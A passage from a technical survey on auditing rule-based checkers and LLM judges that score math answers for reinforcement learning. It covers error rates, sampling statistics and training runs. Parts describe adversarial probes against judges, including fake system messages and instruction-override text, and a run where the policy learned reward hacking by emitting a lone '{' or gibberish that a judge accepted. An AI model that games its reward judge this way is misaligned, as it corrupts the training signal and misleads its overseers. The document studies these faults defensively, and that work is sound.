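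Some acceptances will be correct because many questions share an answer. If a share *p<sub>v</sub>* of the gold answers has the value *v*, a random pair matches with a probability of about

$$\sum_v p_v^2$$

If 6 per cent of the answers are 2 and 5 per cent are 1, those two values alone cause about 30 matches in 5,000 pairs. Skipping pairs with identical strings removes most of these. A person then inspects every remaining acceptance, which usually has one of three explanations:

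- The answers are equal but differ in form, such as 1/2 and 0.5.
- The checker has erased the difference. The DAPO matcher treats "3 hours" and "3 minutes" alike, and a normaliser that deletes `\text{...}` to remove units turns both `\text{yes}` and `\text{no}` into empty strings.
- The checker can read neither answer and treats two failed parses as equal.

The gold self-check passes in all three cases. The third is particularly dangerous because any unreadable answer to those questions would earn the reward.

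One shuffle of 5,000 questions covers only 5,000 of about 25 million possible pairs. If the checker compares normalised strings or parsed values, the tester can cover far more pairs by grouping all the gold answers by their normalised or parsed form and reading the groups that contain different original strings. If the checker allows a numerical tolerance, the tester can sort the numbers and test neighbours to find different answers that the checker treats as equal, such as 20,000 and 20,001.

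### Probing a judge behind the rules

A hybrid checker sends every completion the rules reject to a judge, so the rules' low false-positive rate gives no protection against a judge that accepts nonsense.

Huang and colleagues, in a study led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, measured how often judges do so. They used 13 types of adversarial answer and 471 questions from DeepScaleR. For each question, they drew one answer of each type at random and gave it to the judge with the question and the gold answer, making 6,123 probes per judge. They counted any acceptance as a successful attack.

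Some answers, such as isolated symbols, random characters and simple words of approval, have no content. Others contain claims or explanations that the answer is correct, imitations of system messages, or text meant to override the judge's instructions. The rest vary the presentation with markup, LaTeX, repetition, unusual Unicode characters or a change of language.

The study covered 14 generative judges, which write text before or with their verdict, and two discriminative ones, which return the verdict directly. A selection shows the range:

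| Judge | Kind | Average success | Highest success for one type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Generative | 23.7% | 77.9% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Generative, trained as a judge | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| general-verifier | Generative, trained as a judge | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | Discriminative, trained as a judge | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | Discriminative, trained as a judge | 0.1% | 0.4% |

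As with the off-by-one test, an average can hide an important result. About two-thirds of Qwen2.5-72B's failures came from a single type, imitated system messages, so its low average failure rate of 1.2 per cent understates how often it failed on that type.

Accuracy on ordinary answers does not predict resistance to these attacks either, so a team that chooses a judge by accuracy alone may pick one that is easier to fool. Huang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B from a general 1.5B model. Training raised its precision on answers the rules had not accepted from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but also raised the attacks' average success rate from 12.3 to 18.8 per cent.

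Huang and colleagues suggest that generative judges are weaker because an answer can steer the text they write before the verdict. This is plausible, but both discriminative judges come from the same project, xVerify, so their training data could also explain the difference. Training as a judge is not enough by itself, since general-verifier was also trained as one. A team that needs a judge still has good reason to try a discriminative one first.

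A policy will not necessarily exploit a judge that fails these probes. The untrained 1.5B model caused no visible reward hacking in the training run, perhaps because the policy was too weak to find the model's faults. A stronger policy might find them. Simple filters can also remove some of the risk by rejecting certain answers before they reach the judge, such as an empty answer, a lone symbol, or 1,000 characters where the gold answer is one integer.

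### What a clean result supports

A single false acceptance proves that the checker has a fault, but passing every test shows only that none of the tested inputs caused a failure.

Statistics can add something if the inputs are independent draws from the completions of interest. Suppose the checker fails on a share *p* of them. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval:

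$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which works because −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent. Huang and colleagues trained on 8,192 completions per step (1,024 questions with 8 completions each). If all of those completions were wrong, up to eight could earn a false reward at every step at that rate. Lowering the bound to less than one per step would take about 25,000 clean trials.

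Test inputs for a checker are rarely independent draws of this kind. A thousand integers that all take the same path through the code are closer to one trial than to a thousand. If Xin had tested only gold answers below 10,000, the SymPy cascade would have rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers. The rule of three would then put the cascade's failure rate below 0.28 per cent, even though the cascade accepts every off-by-one answer above the threshold.

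Training also breaks the assumption because it changes the distribution of the policy's completions. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong completion that the policy writes once in 100,000 attempts. A test on 3,000 samples has a 3 per cent chance of including it. At 8,192 completions per step, it appears about once every 12 training steps. If the other seven completions in its group fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and makes it more likely. The rate measured in the test was correct for the original policy but may soon be far too low.

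Passing a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a judge is robust. In work that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers trained judges to resist strings found in an earlier search, but a new search found strings that these judges accepted in 8.75 to 31 per cent of cases. After each repair, a team that relies on a judge should therefore rerun the old probes and search for new strings.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a fault depends mainly on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. A fault's frequency in the test is therefore a poor guide to whether it should be fixed first. For example, accepting 10,001 for 10,000 helps only a policy that has almost solved the problem. A checker that accepts infinity would reward the same worthless answer on every numerical question, so that fault should be fixed first even if it appeared only once in the test.

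## Labelled samples of rejected answers

Tests built from gold answers can show which forms a checker rejects, but not how often the policy produces them. To estimate the false-negative rate on real outputs, a team runs the checker on the policy's completions and has people or a judge recheck a sample of the rejected answers. Every false negative is among the rejections, so labelling those finds false negatives much faster than labelling completions at random.

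### Drawing the sample

The team should sample completions from the model that training will start with, using questions drawn at random from the training set and the same prompt, temperature and length limit as in training. It should do this before filtering questions by solve rate, because a filter like the Skywork-OR1 team's also removes questions whose correct answers the checker always rejects.

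The team then runs the production reward function and stores each verdict with the extracted answer, counting timeouts and crashes separately. It draws a random sample of the rejections, and a labeller compares each answer with the gold answer while looking at the question. Huang and colleagues instructed both their human annotators and their judge to read the question and the gold answer and decide, without solving the problem, whether the extracted answer is equivalent to the gold answer.

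These instructions make labelling quick, but a labeller who never solves the problem will rarely notice a wrong gold answer. It helps to offer separate labels for a suspicious gold answer and for cases the team's written rules don't settle. Mixing in some accepted answers also helps, because a labeller who knows the checker rejected every answer may start to expect a particular verdict.

### From rejections to a false-negative rate

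Suppose the policy generates 10,000 completions. The checker accepts 6,000 and rejects 4,000. A labeller reads 200 randomly chosen rejections and finds that 30 are correct. The false omission rate is therefore about 30/200, or 15 per cent, which suggests about 600 false negatives among the 4,000 rejections.

The false-negative rate has a different denominator, the number of correct answers. If *A* is the number of accepted answers, *R* the number of rejected ones and φ the false omission rate, and if every accepted answer is right, the false-negative rate is

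$$F = \frac{\varphi R}{A + \varphi R} = \frac{600}{6{,}000 + 600} \approx 9.1\%$$

A sample of 200 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval for a share φ observed in *n* labels is

$$\frac{\varphi + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\varphi(1-\varphi)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Here it runs from 10.7 to 20.6 per cent, or from about 430 to 820 false negatives, and the false-negative rate could be anywhere from 6.7 to 12.1 per cent. With 800 labels and the same share of correct answers, the range would narrow to between 7.8 and 10.5 per cent.

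The formula assumes that the checker accepted no wrong answers, which a small sample is enough to test. If a labeller reads 100 accepted answers and finds no mistakes, then by the rule of three, up to 3 per cent of all accepted answers could still be wrong. That would be 180 of the 6,000, and removing them would raise the estimate only from 9.1 to 9.3 per cent.

The interval also describes only these 10,000 completions. A team usually wants the rate on the whole dataset, and one completion for each of 10,000 questions estimates that rate better than eight for each of 1,250. A checker that rejects one correct answer to a question will often reject the others too, because they tend to have the same form. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the 87,000 false negatives came from only 40,000 questions, so an affected question had, on average, more than two among its four completions.

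### Sampling rare answer types

A simple random sample may contain only a handful of sets or text answers, the types a checker is most likely to get wrong. The team can split the rejections into strata by answer type and label a fixed number from each. The estimate must then give each stratum its true size. If stratum *h* has *R<sub>h</sub>* rejections and the labeller finds *k<sub>h</sub>* correct answers among *n<sub>h</sub>*, the estimated number of false negatives is

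$$\sum_h R_h \, \frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

Here is an invented breakdown of the 4,000 rejections:

| Gold answer | Rejected | Labelled | Correct | Estimated false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,400 | 80 | 3 | 90 |
| Expression | 1,000 | 60 | 15 | 250 |
| Set, interval or text | 600 | 60 | 26 | 260 |
| All | 4,000 | 200 | 44 | 600 |

The labeller found 44 correct answers in the sample of 200, or 22 per cent. Applying that rate to all 4,000 rejections would give 880 false negatives, nearly 50 per cent more than the correct estimate, because sets and text answers make up a far larger share of the sample than of the rejections. Sets, intervals and text are the place to start repairs, because they account for 43 per cent of the false negatives but only 15 per cent of the rejections.

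Stratification also makes the estimated total a little more precise. The 95 per cent margin is about 170 false negatives either way, compared with about 200 for a simple random sample of the same size. Besides answer type, other useful ways to divide the rejections are by data source and by whether the extractor found an answer.

### Correcting for wrong labels

People and judges make mistakes, and even a small error rate can distort the result. Let the labeller's sensitivity *s* be the share of correct answers that it labels correct, and its specificity *c* the share of wrong answers that it labels wrong. If φ is the true false omission rate, the observed rate is *s*φ + (1 − *c*)(1 − φ). Solving for φ gives

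$$\varphi = \frac{\varphi_{\text{obs}} + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, the observed 15 per cent becomes (0.15 − 0.03)/0.92, or about 13.0 per cent. Of the 30 answers labelled correct, about 5 were actually incorrect. The estimated false-negative rate falls from 9.1 to 8.0 per cent.

Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because most rejected answers are wrong, and the judge could mislabel any of these as correct. If specificity were 0.90, the corrected figure would be only 5.9 per cent. With specificity unchanged and sensitivity lowered to 0.85, it would be 14.6 per cent. The problem is worst for a weak policy. If only 3 per cent of the rejected answers are correct, the same judge will label 5.8 per cent of them correct, and about half of those labels will be wrong.

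The two rates are also estimates. Suppose the specificity of 0.97 comes from a test on 100 wrong answers, three of which the judge labelled correct. The Wilson interval for specificity then runs from about 0.92 to 0.99, and this uncertainty alone could put the corrected figure anywhere between 7.6 and 14.9 per cent.

Another method estimates the number of false negatives without using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels all 4,000 rejections, and people check random samples of its "correct" and "wrong" labels. Suppose the judge labels 600 answers correct and 3,400 wrong, and people check 100 of each. They find that 92 of the answers labelled "correct" and 1 of those labelled "wrong" are actually correct. The estimate is 0.92 × 600 + 0.01 × 3,400, or 586 false negatives. The single correct answer in the "wrong" sample accounts for 34 of these, but the Wilson interval for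 that 34 runs from 6 to 185. People should therefore spend most of their time checking "wrong" labels, even though they'll find few correct answers there.

Judges make larger samples practical, and the same procedure can run while a model trains. Cai and colleagues send a random share of the checker's rejections to a small judge, then divide the number it overturns by that share to estimate how many it would overturn in total (Horvitz–Thompson estimation).

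### An audit of 226,000 rejections

Xu and colleagues carried out the largest audit of rejections discussed here. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to generate four completions for each of more than 250,000 Big-Math problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They graded the answers with PRIME's checker and kept 226,000 boxed answers that it rejected. The audit therefore excluded correct answers that were not boxed.

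Two models then labelled the rejected answers, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct without extended reasoning and Grok-3-mini after reasoning. An answer counted as a false negative only if both models labelled it as correct. This was true of 87,000 answers, or 38.5 per cent of those rejected. In CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems, the share was above 50 per cent.

Requiring both judges to agree reduces false alarms but misses more correct answers. If each judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97 and they erred independently, the pair would have a specificity of 0.999 but a sensitivity of only 0.90. Judges often err on the same answers, so the gain in specificity is probably smaller.

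The team manually checked 200 of the 87,000 rejected answers labelled correct and found one mistake, an answer with a missing component. The upper limit of the Wilson interval for the share of such mistakes is 2.8 per cent, so wrong labels inflate the false omission rate of 38.5 per cent by about one point at most. The check did not cover the 139,000 rejected answers that at least one judge had considered wrong. If 5 per cent of those were correct, the false omission rate would be about 42 per cent.

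Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into seven classes with 31 subcategories and had Grok-3-mini label the affected questions. One example from each class gives an idea of the range:

| Class | Gold answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language and context | `16,3,1,1` | `w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1` |
| Formatting | `18.8^\circ` | `18.8` |
| Notation | `(-\infty, -5)` | `k < -5` |
| Equivalent expressions | `2^{-2/3}` | `\frac{1}{\sqrt[3]{4}}` |
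| Numerical form | `1.27\%` | `1.3\%` |
| Sets and lists | `(1,2,3)` | `(1;2;3)` |
| Choice of symbols | `\alpha, \beta` | `a, b` |

Language was the most common cause, followed by formatting and then notation. In Xin's rewrites, by contrast, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures for math-verify with LaTeX extraction. The two tests used different checkers, and their answers also came from different sources. A suite of rewrites contains only the changes its author programmed, and a rule is unlikely to turn a bare list into one that names its variables.

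Teachers would disagree about whether several of the examples are correct. Whether 1.3% is acceptable for a reference answer of 1.27% depends on the rounding the question allows, and writing *a* for α is wrong if the question has already defined α. The class for numerical form also includes 85.71 for 600/7. A team with strict rules about form would count fewer than 87,000 false negatives, so the figure depends on the labelling policy as well as the checker.

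### Why 38.5 per cent is not the false-negative rate

The abstract presents the result as a share of "model-generated responses", but the denominator is the 226,000 rejected answers. The number of completions makes it possible to estimate the other shares. Four completions for each of 250,000 problems make about one million:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False omission rate | 87,000/226,000 | 38.5% |
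| False negatives as a share of all completions | 87,000/1,000,000 | 8.7% |
| False-negative rate | 87,000/(774,000 + 87,000) | 10.1% |

The last row assumes that the checker accepted all the other 774,000 completions and that they were all correct. Some completions will have reached the length limit or left out the boxed answer. If 20 per cent of the million had no boxed answer, the checker could have accepted at most 574,000, and the false-negative rate among boxed answers would be 13.2 per cent. Wrong answers that the checker accepted, or false negatives that the two judges missed, would also raise the rate.

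The rate is very unlikely to have been anywhere near 38.5 per cent. That would require the checker to have accepted only 139,000 correct answers, with the other 635,000 completions either lacking a box or being wrongly accepted. The likely rate of 10 to 13 per cent is still a serious loss of reward, but it is much lower than the abstract suggests.

### Recall on labelled completions

Huang and colleagues measured recall directly by labelling accepted as well as rejected answers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training sets: MATH, DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. Four models supplied the completions, two for each question, and GPT-4o labelled the resulting 8,000 examples.

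Two student volunteers labelled 1,000 examples, 200 from each of the four sets and 200 from WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. GPT-4o agreed closely with them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93 overall and 0.91 on the two hardest sets, Skywork-OR1 and WebInstruct-Verified.

The most detailed results are for completions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table gives the share of correct answers that each checker accepted. The average covers only the four mathematics sets.

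| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl's MATH checker | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen grader | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| math-verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

In the table, 86 per cent is the average recall of verl's string matcher, the weakest of the three checkers, though the paper's introduction gives it as the average for rule-based checkers in general. The often-quoted 0.78 on Skywork-OR1 is also the string matcher's recall. Math-verify rejected 7 per cent of the correct answers on average and 12 per cent on Skywork-OR1, both roughly half the string matcher's rates.

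All three checkers were much worse on WebInstruct-Verified. The best accepted only 58 per cent of the correct answers, and math-verify accepted fewer than half. A team that moves from mathematics to general science therefore can't reuse the error rate from an earlier audit, even if it keeps the same checker.

Huang and colleagues report precision above 99 per cent in mathematics, although their more detailed table gives 98.8 per cent for math-verify on Skywork-OR1. This supports the assumption that nearly all accepted answers are correct, at least for datasets with short mathematical answers.

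Small differences in recall between the checkers could be due to chance. If the four models supplied equal numbers of completions, each dataset has at most 500 from the 32B model, and a recall of 0.88 has a margin of error of about three percentage points. That could account for the gap between 0.86 and 0.88 on Skywork-OR1, but the gap between 0.78 and 0.88 is much harder to attribute to chance.

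The study also found that math-verify's recall was lower for stronger models. The two DeepSeek models, which write long chains of reasoning, averaged 0.92, and the two weaker Qwen models scored higher. Huang and colleagues explain that weak models mostly solve easy questions, whose answers tend to be simple, while strong models also solve hard questions, whose answers are more often long expressions.

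This explanation is plausible, and if it is correct, an audit of the starting policy underestimates the losses later in training. But the stronger models had also been fine-tuned differently and reasoned in a different style, so their formatting could be part of the cause. Comparing the models only on questions that all four had solved would separate the two explanations.

### Putting three audits on a common footing

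In a third count, Cai and colleagues found 52 false negatives in 500 items, which matches the 10.4 per cent that Gupta and Joshi list for a rule-based checker on MATH-500. Unlike the earlier counts, this one divides by all items, including those the model got wrong, so the false-negative rate among correct answers must be higher.

Converting the count to a rate requires the number of answers the checker accepted. In the main results of Cai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 52.0 per cent on MATH500 before training and 78.9 per cent after training with rule-based rewards. If the 52 false negatives came from a model with the first score, the checker accepted 260 answers, so the false-negative rate was 52/312, or 16.7 per cent, and the false omission rate was 22 per cent. With the second score, the rates would be about 11.6 per cent and 49 per cent.

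Huang and colleagues tested judges, and a baseline that guesses at random, on the 32B model's answers that math-verify had not accepted. The baseline's precision is the share of the answers it labels correct that are actually correct. Because it guesses at random, this should equal the share of correct answers among all the unaccepted answers, which makes it an indirect estimate of math-verify's false omission rate. The baseline's precision was 0.24 on MATH, 0.18 on both ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1, and 0.07 on DeepScaleR.

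By chance, the guesser found only 30 per cent of the correct answers on DeepScaleR, when it should have found about half. Multiplying each precision by 0.5 and dividing by the guesser's recall corrects for this chance variation. The false omission rates are then about 23 per cent for MATH, 12 per cent for DeepScaleR, 18 per cent for ORZ-Math and 20 per cent for Skywork-OR1. Together with the recall figures, these rates imply that the 32B model answered between 67 and 86 per cent of the questions correctly, which is believable.

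| | Xu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | PRIME | math-verify | Rule-based |
| Questions | Big-Math | Four mathematics sets | MATH500 |
| Share of all completions | 8.7% | about 5% | **10.4%** |
| False omission rate | **38.5%** | 12–23% | 22–49% |
| False-negative rate | 10–13% | **7%** | 12–17% |

The bold figures come directly from the published counts or recall rates, and the others depend on the assumptions above. The results range from 7 to 38.5 per cent before conversion, but much of that spread comes from differences in denominators. As false-negative rates, they range from about 7 to 17 per cent.

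The remaining differences cannot be used to rank the checkers, because each audit used its own questions, models and labelling rules. Even for math-verify alone, the rate was 5 per cent on MATH and 12 per cent on Skywork-OR1. For planning, a team might expect a checker to reject roughly one correct answer in ten on a mixed mathematics dataset, then replace that guess with the rate from its own audit.

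The false omission rate is the least useful of the three for comparing checkers, because it rises as the policy improves, even if the checker's error rates stay the same. A team that tracks only this rate could mistakenly think its checker had gotten worse.

### Disputed cases with complex answers

The audits above mostly involve fairly short answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) looked at graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They built Principia VerifyBench to test whether math-verify or OpenAI's o3 judges such answers better. Principia VerifyBench is separate from VerifyBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests checkers and judges across several subjects.

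The team generated answers with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and picked 200 cases where math-verify and o3 disagreed. Only math-verify accepted the answer in 100 of them, and only o3 did in the other 100. Two people labelled each case and could answer "I don't know". The test kept the 168 cases on which they gave the same verdict. The answer matched the reference in 75 of these and did not in 93.

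Math-verify's verdict matched the human label in 5.95 per cent of the cases, and o3's matched it in 94.05 per cent. The figures add up to 100 because the test includes only cases where the two disagreed. Neither figure measures accuracy on ordinary answers. If the two agreed on 95 per cent of all answers, for example, the test would cover only the remaining 5 per cent.

The published precision and recall make it possible to reconstruct the individual counts:

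| | math-verify accepts, o3 rejects | math-verify rejects, o3 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the reference | 5 | 70 |
| Answer does not match | 88 | 5 |

The 70 false negatives fit the earlier evidence, but the 88 false positives are surprising given the near-perfect precision on simpler answers. The table shows that math-verify makes both kinds of mistake on complex answers, but not which is more common in practice, because the team chose equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement. A team with such a dataset should therefore label some accepted answers too, rather than assume they are all correct.

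In one published false negative, the reference answer is `-4n\mathrm{i}` and the model's answer is `-4in`. Aggarwal and colleagues blame both the order of the symbols and the two ways of writing *i*. The more likely cause is that the parser reads the upright i and the italic *i* as different symbols. The order probably doesn't matter, since SymPy treats *in* and *ni* as the same product. In another example, the product in a generating function runs over *n* in one answer and *m* in the other, and the reference begins with the words "The generating function is". The two products are equal, but to confirm this a checker has to strip the words and recognise that the name of the index doesn't matter.

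Dropping the 32 cases on which the annotators disagreed makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. Ambiguous answers also occur in training, where the reward function must score them.

### False negatives that judges miss

A judge with low recall makes a checker look better than it is. Huang and colleagues tested judges on answers that math-verify had not accepted, using GPT-4o's labels as the ground truth. The table below gives averages over the four mathematics sets. The last column estimates the share of rejections each judge would label correct if 15 per cent were actually correct and the judge's precision and recall stayed the same.

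| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported false omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.51 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.79 | 0.59 | 11.2% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 | 0.78 | 13.0% |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 14.3% |

Qwen2.5-7B would miss about half of the false negatives, and a team that trusted its labels would underestimate the problem by more than a third. The estimate from general-verifier is close to the truth partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. General-verifier would still miss 84 of 600 false negatives, and those could all be of one type.

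The comparison favours the judges trained for this task, xVerify and general-verifier, because they received the question and the general models did not. Without the question, a judge cannot determine whether 45 means 45 degrees, which would match π/4. In the Principia test, where the judge receives the question, the general model Qwen3-4B recognised 93 per cent of the matching answers, while CompassVerifier-3B, trained as a judge, recognised only 65 per cent. The tests used different answers, so a team should try several judges on answers its own checker rejected and always include the question in the prompt.

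High agreement on a mixed set of examples can also hide poor labels on the rejected answers. Accepted answers are usually easy to label because they match the reference closely. Suppose the checker rejected 25 of 100 completions, and GPT-4o disagrees with people on 3 of the 100. If all three are rejections, GPT-4o disagrees with people on 12 per cent of the rejected answers, four times the overall rate. A kappa of 0.93 on a mixture of accepted and rejected answers is therefore reassuring about recall, but it is weaker evidence that the labels are reliable in an audit of rejections alone.

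A second judge may miss the same errors as the first. The two models may share training data, and both may fail to see that two long expressions are equal. For numerical or algebraic answers, the team can check equality by substituting random values for the variables and comparing the results. For text answers, a person has to read a sample of those the judges marked wrong.

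## Training runs with better and worse checkers

Researchers measure how much a checker's errors harm the trained model by training the same model with different checkers, or by deliberately adding errors to a reliable checker. A labelled sample can show that a checker rejects one correct answer in ten, but not how much worse this will make the model.

### Why the average error rate is not enough

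Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability 0.2, and GRPO samples eight completions for that question. Even a perfect checker will reject all eight with probability 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or 16.8 per cent, in which case the question provides no learning signal.

Now suppose the checker also rejects 14 per cent of correct answers. If it does so at random, each completion passes with probability 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.172, and the share of all-rejected groups rises to 22.1 per cent. If the 14 per cent instead consists of whole questions whose correct answers the checker can never accept, the share is 28.4 per cent. For a success probability *p*, a false-negative rate ρ<sup>−</sup> and *G* completions, the two shares are

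$$\text{random: } \bigl(1-p(1-\rho^-)\bigr)^G \qquad \text{whole questions: } \rho^- + (1-\rho^-)(1-p)^G$$

The difference grows as the policy improves:

| Chance of a correct answer | Perfect checker | 14% at random | 14% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 22.1% | 28.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 14.3% |
| 0.8 | under 0.001% | 0.01% | 14.0% |

A checker that errs at random still accepts at least one of a good policy's answers to nearly every question. But if the checker can't accept any answer to a question, the policy never learns from that question. Errors concentrated in certain questions therefore harm training more than the same number of errors spread at random.

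The all-rejected share measures only part of the harm from random errors, which also reach groups that do produce an update. In those groups, a rejected correct answer gets a negative advantage. Errors confined to whole questions don't affect the signal from other questions.

Real checkers fall between the two cases. Gupta and Joshi cite Xin's measurement of an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight completions for the same question. A correlation of 0 would mean independent errors, and 1 would mean all or nothing. If rejection rates varied that much between questions, following a beta distribution, the 14 per cent would result in about 25 per cent of groups being all rejected at *p* = 0.2. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

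Xu and colleagues saw a gap of this kind in a real run. Early in training, PRIME's checker marked every completion wrong for 50 per cent of the questions, while their two language-model annotators did so for only 35 per cent. The researchers had chosen questions with known false negatives, so an ordinary dataset should show a smaller gap.

### Rules against hybrid checkers

Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no earlier instruction training. One run took its rewards from math-verify alone, while the others used hybrid checkers built on it. Each run took about three days on 32 H100 GPUs.

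For the two mathematics datasets, the table gives the average score on six benchmarks. For WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science, it gives the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Source of the reward | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| math-verify | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
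| Hybrid, untrained 1.5B judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| Hybrid, general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Hybrid, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The untrained judge added 2.3 points on DeepScaleR and increased training time by 25.7 per cent. The gap did not close with further training, so Huang and colleagues conclude that extra compute cannot replace a better checker.

The size of the gain is less certain. The hybrid run beat the rules on all six benchmarks, but the largest gain, 5.1 points, came on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Without AIME, the average gain is 1.7 points. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the paper reports one result per checker, with no spread between random seeds. General-verifier gave similar gains on two mathematics datasets, which makes the result more convincing.

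In the science run, training with math-verify raised the GPQA score by 5 points, even though math-verify had accepted fewer than half of the correct answers in that dataset's labelled sample. The hybrid with general-verifier added only 3.6 points more, or seven questions out of 198. A policy can apparently learn a good deal from a checker that rejects half of its correct answers, as long as the checker rarely accepts wrong ones.

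### A judge that the policy learned to fool

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning had made R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B more accurate but easier to fool, and in training the second property decided the result.

At each checkpoint, the team sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers independently. For about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the reward and GPT-4o's grades stayed close together. Then the reward jumped while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply. The policy had begun to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepted, such as a single character like "{" or a long stretch of meaningless text. The reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged in the same way at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified.

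The table understates the damage on DeepScaleR because the 55.6 comes from the best checkpoint. The last checkpoint was much worse, but the training reward alone would have made it look like the model was making sudden progress.

Another run used xVerify-3B-Ia, the discriminative judge that had resisted nearly all the adversarial probes. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades, and the policy's AIME 2024 score was still rising when it reached 21.7 per cent at step 550. The best score in the run with the untrained judge was 20.4 per cent. The difference is less than half a problem, so the run is evidence that xVerify is a safe choice, but not that it produces a better policy.

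### Why more accurate checkers bring modest gains

Xu and colleagues' judge, TinyV, is also a 1.5B model, and it looks only at answers that PRIME's checker has rejected. They fine-tuned it on 159,000 labelled answers, half of them correct, and had it answer "True" or "False" without reasoning first, because a version that reasoned took too long to be practical. TinyV added only 6 per cent to training time.

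The table compares runs on the same 5,000 Big-Math questions, with PRIME's checker alone and with TinyV behind it.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, PRIME | Qwen2.5-7B, TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 | 62.65 | 69.08 |
| MATH500 | 72.40 | 73.40 | 79.80 | 80.80 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 | 48.19 | 53.01 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.65 | 32.40 | 38.04 | 37.00 |
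| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 | 57.17 | 59.97 |

The averages rise by 2.6 and 2.8 points, but most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, the team's own test set. On the other three sets, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The 4.8-point gain on AMC corresponds to four questions.

The grading may hide part of TinyV's benefit. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, while PRIME's checker graded the other three sets. A policy trained with TinyV is under less pressure to write answers in a form that PRIME's checker can parse, and the checker would then mark some of its correct answers wrong. Grading all four sets with the same independent judge would show how much of the difference is real.

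Gupta and Joshi report an even smaller gain for xVerify. It classifies answers far more accurately than math-verify, but using it for rewards improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. The policy trained with math-verify learned to put its answers in a box, which eliminated many of the false negatives that had made math-verify look worse in a static test.

Some false negatives disappear during training because the policy learns the accepted format. With a better checker, the policy doesn't have to learn that format first, but the lasting advantage is on questions where no format would help. A team can estimate that advantage by counting the questions on which the checker rejects every correct completion, instead of counting rejected completions. Cai and colleagues instead correct the training update for the checker's estimated error rate. Gupta and Joshi put the gains from this method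 at 1.2 to 2.8 points over plain rule-based rewards.

A poor judge can leave the policy worse than it was before training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, this happened with judges that were 81 per cent accurate or less, while judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved the policy. In another, the best score was 0.704 with rewards from a 4B judge and 0.871 with rewards from a 30B judge.

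### What *J* predicts

Two real checkers can differ in how often they err, whether they tend to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and which answers they misjudge, so an experiment that compares them changes several things at once. Researchers can vary these separately by injecting errors into a reliable checker.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors only slow learning down or also change where it ends. Their theory uses *J*, which is one minus both error rates. Let *p* be the policy's accuracy on a question and *s* the share of completions that the checker accepts, rightly or wrongly. For very large groups, and with all correct answers treated alike and all wrong ones treated alike, GRPO changes the accuracy at the rate

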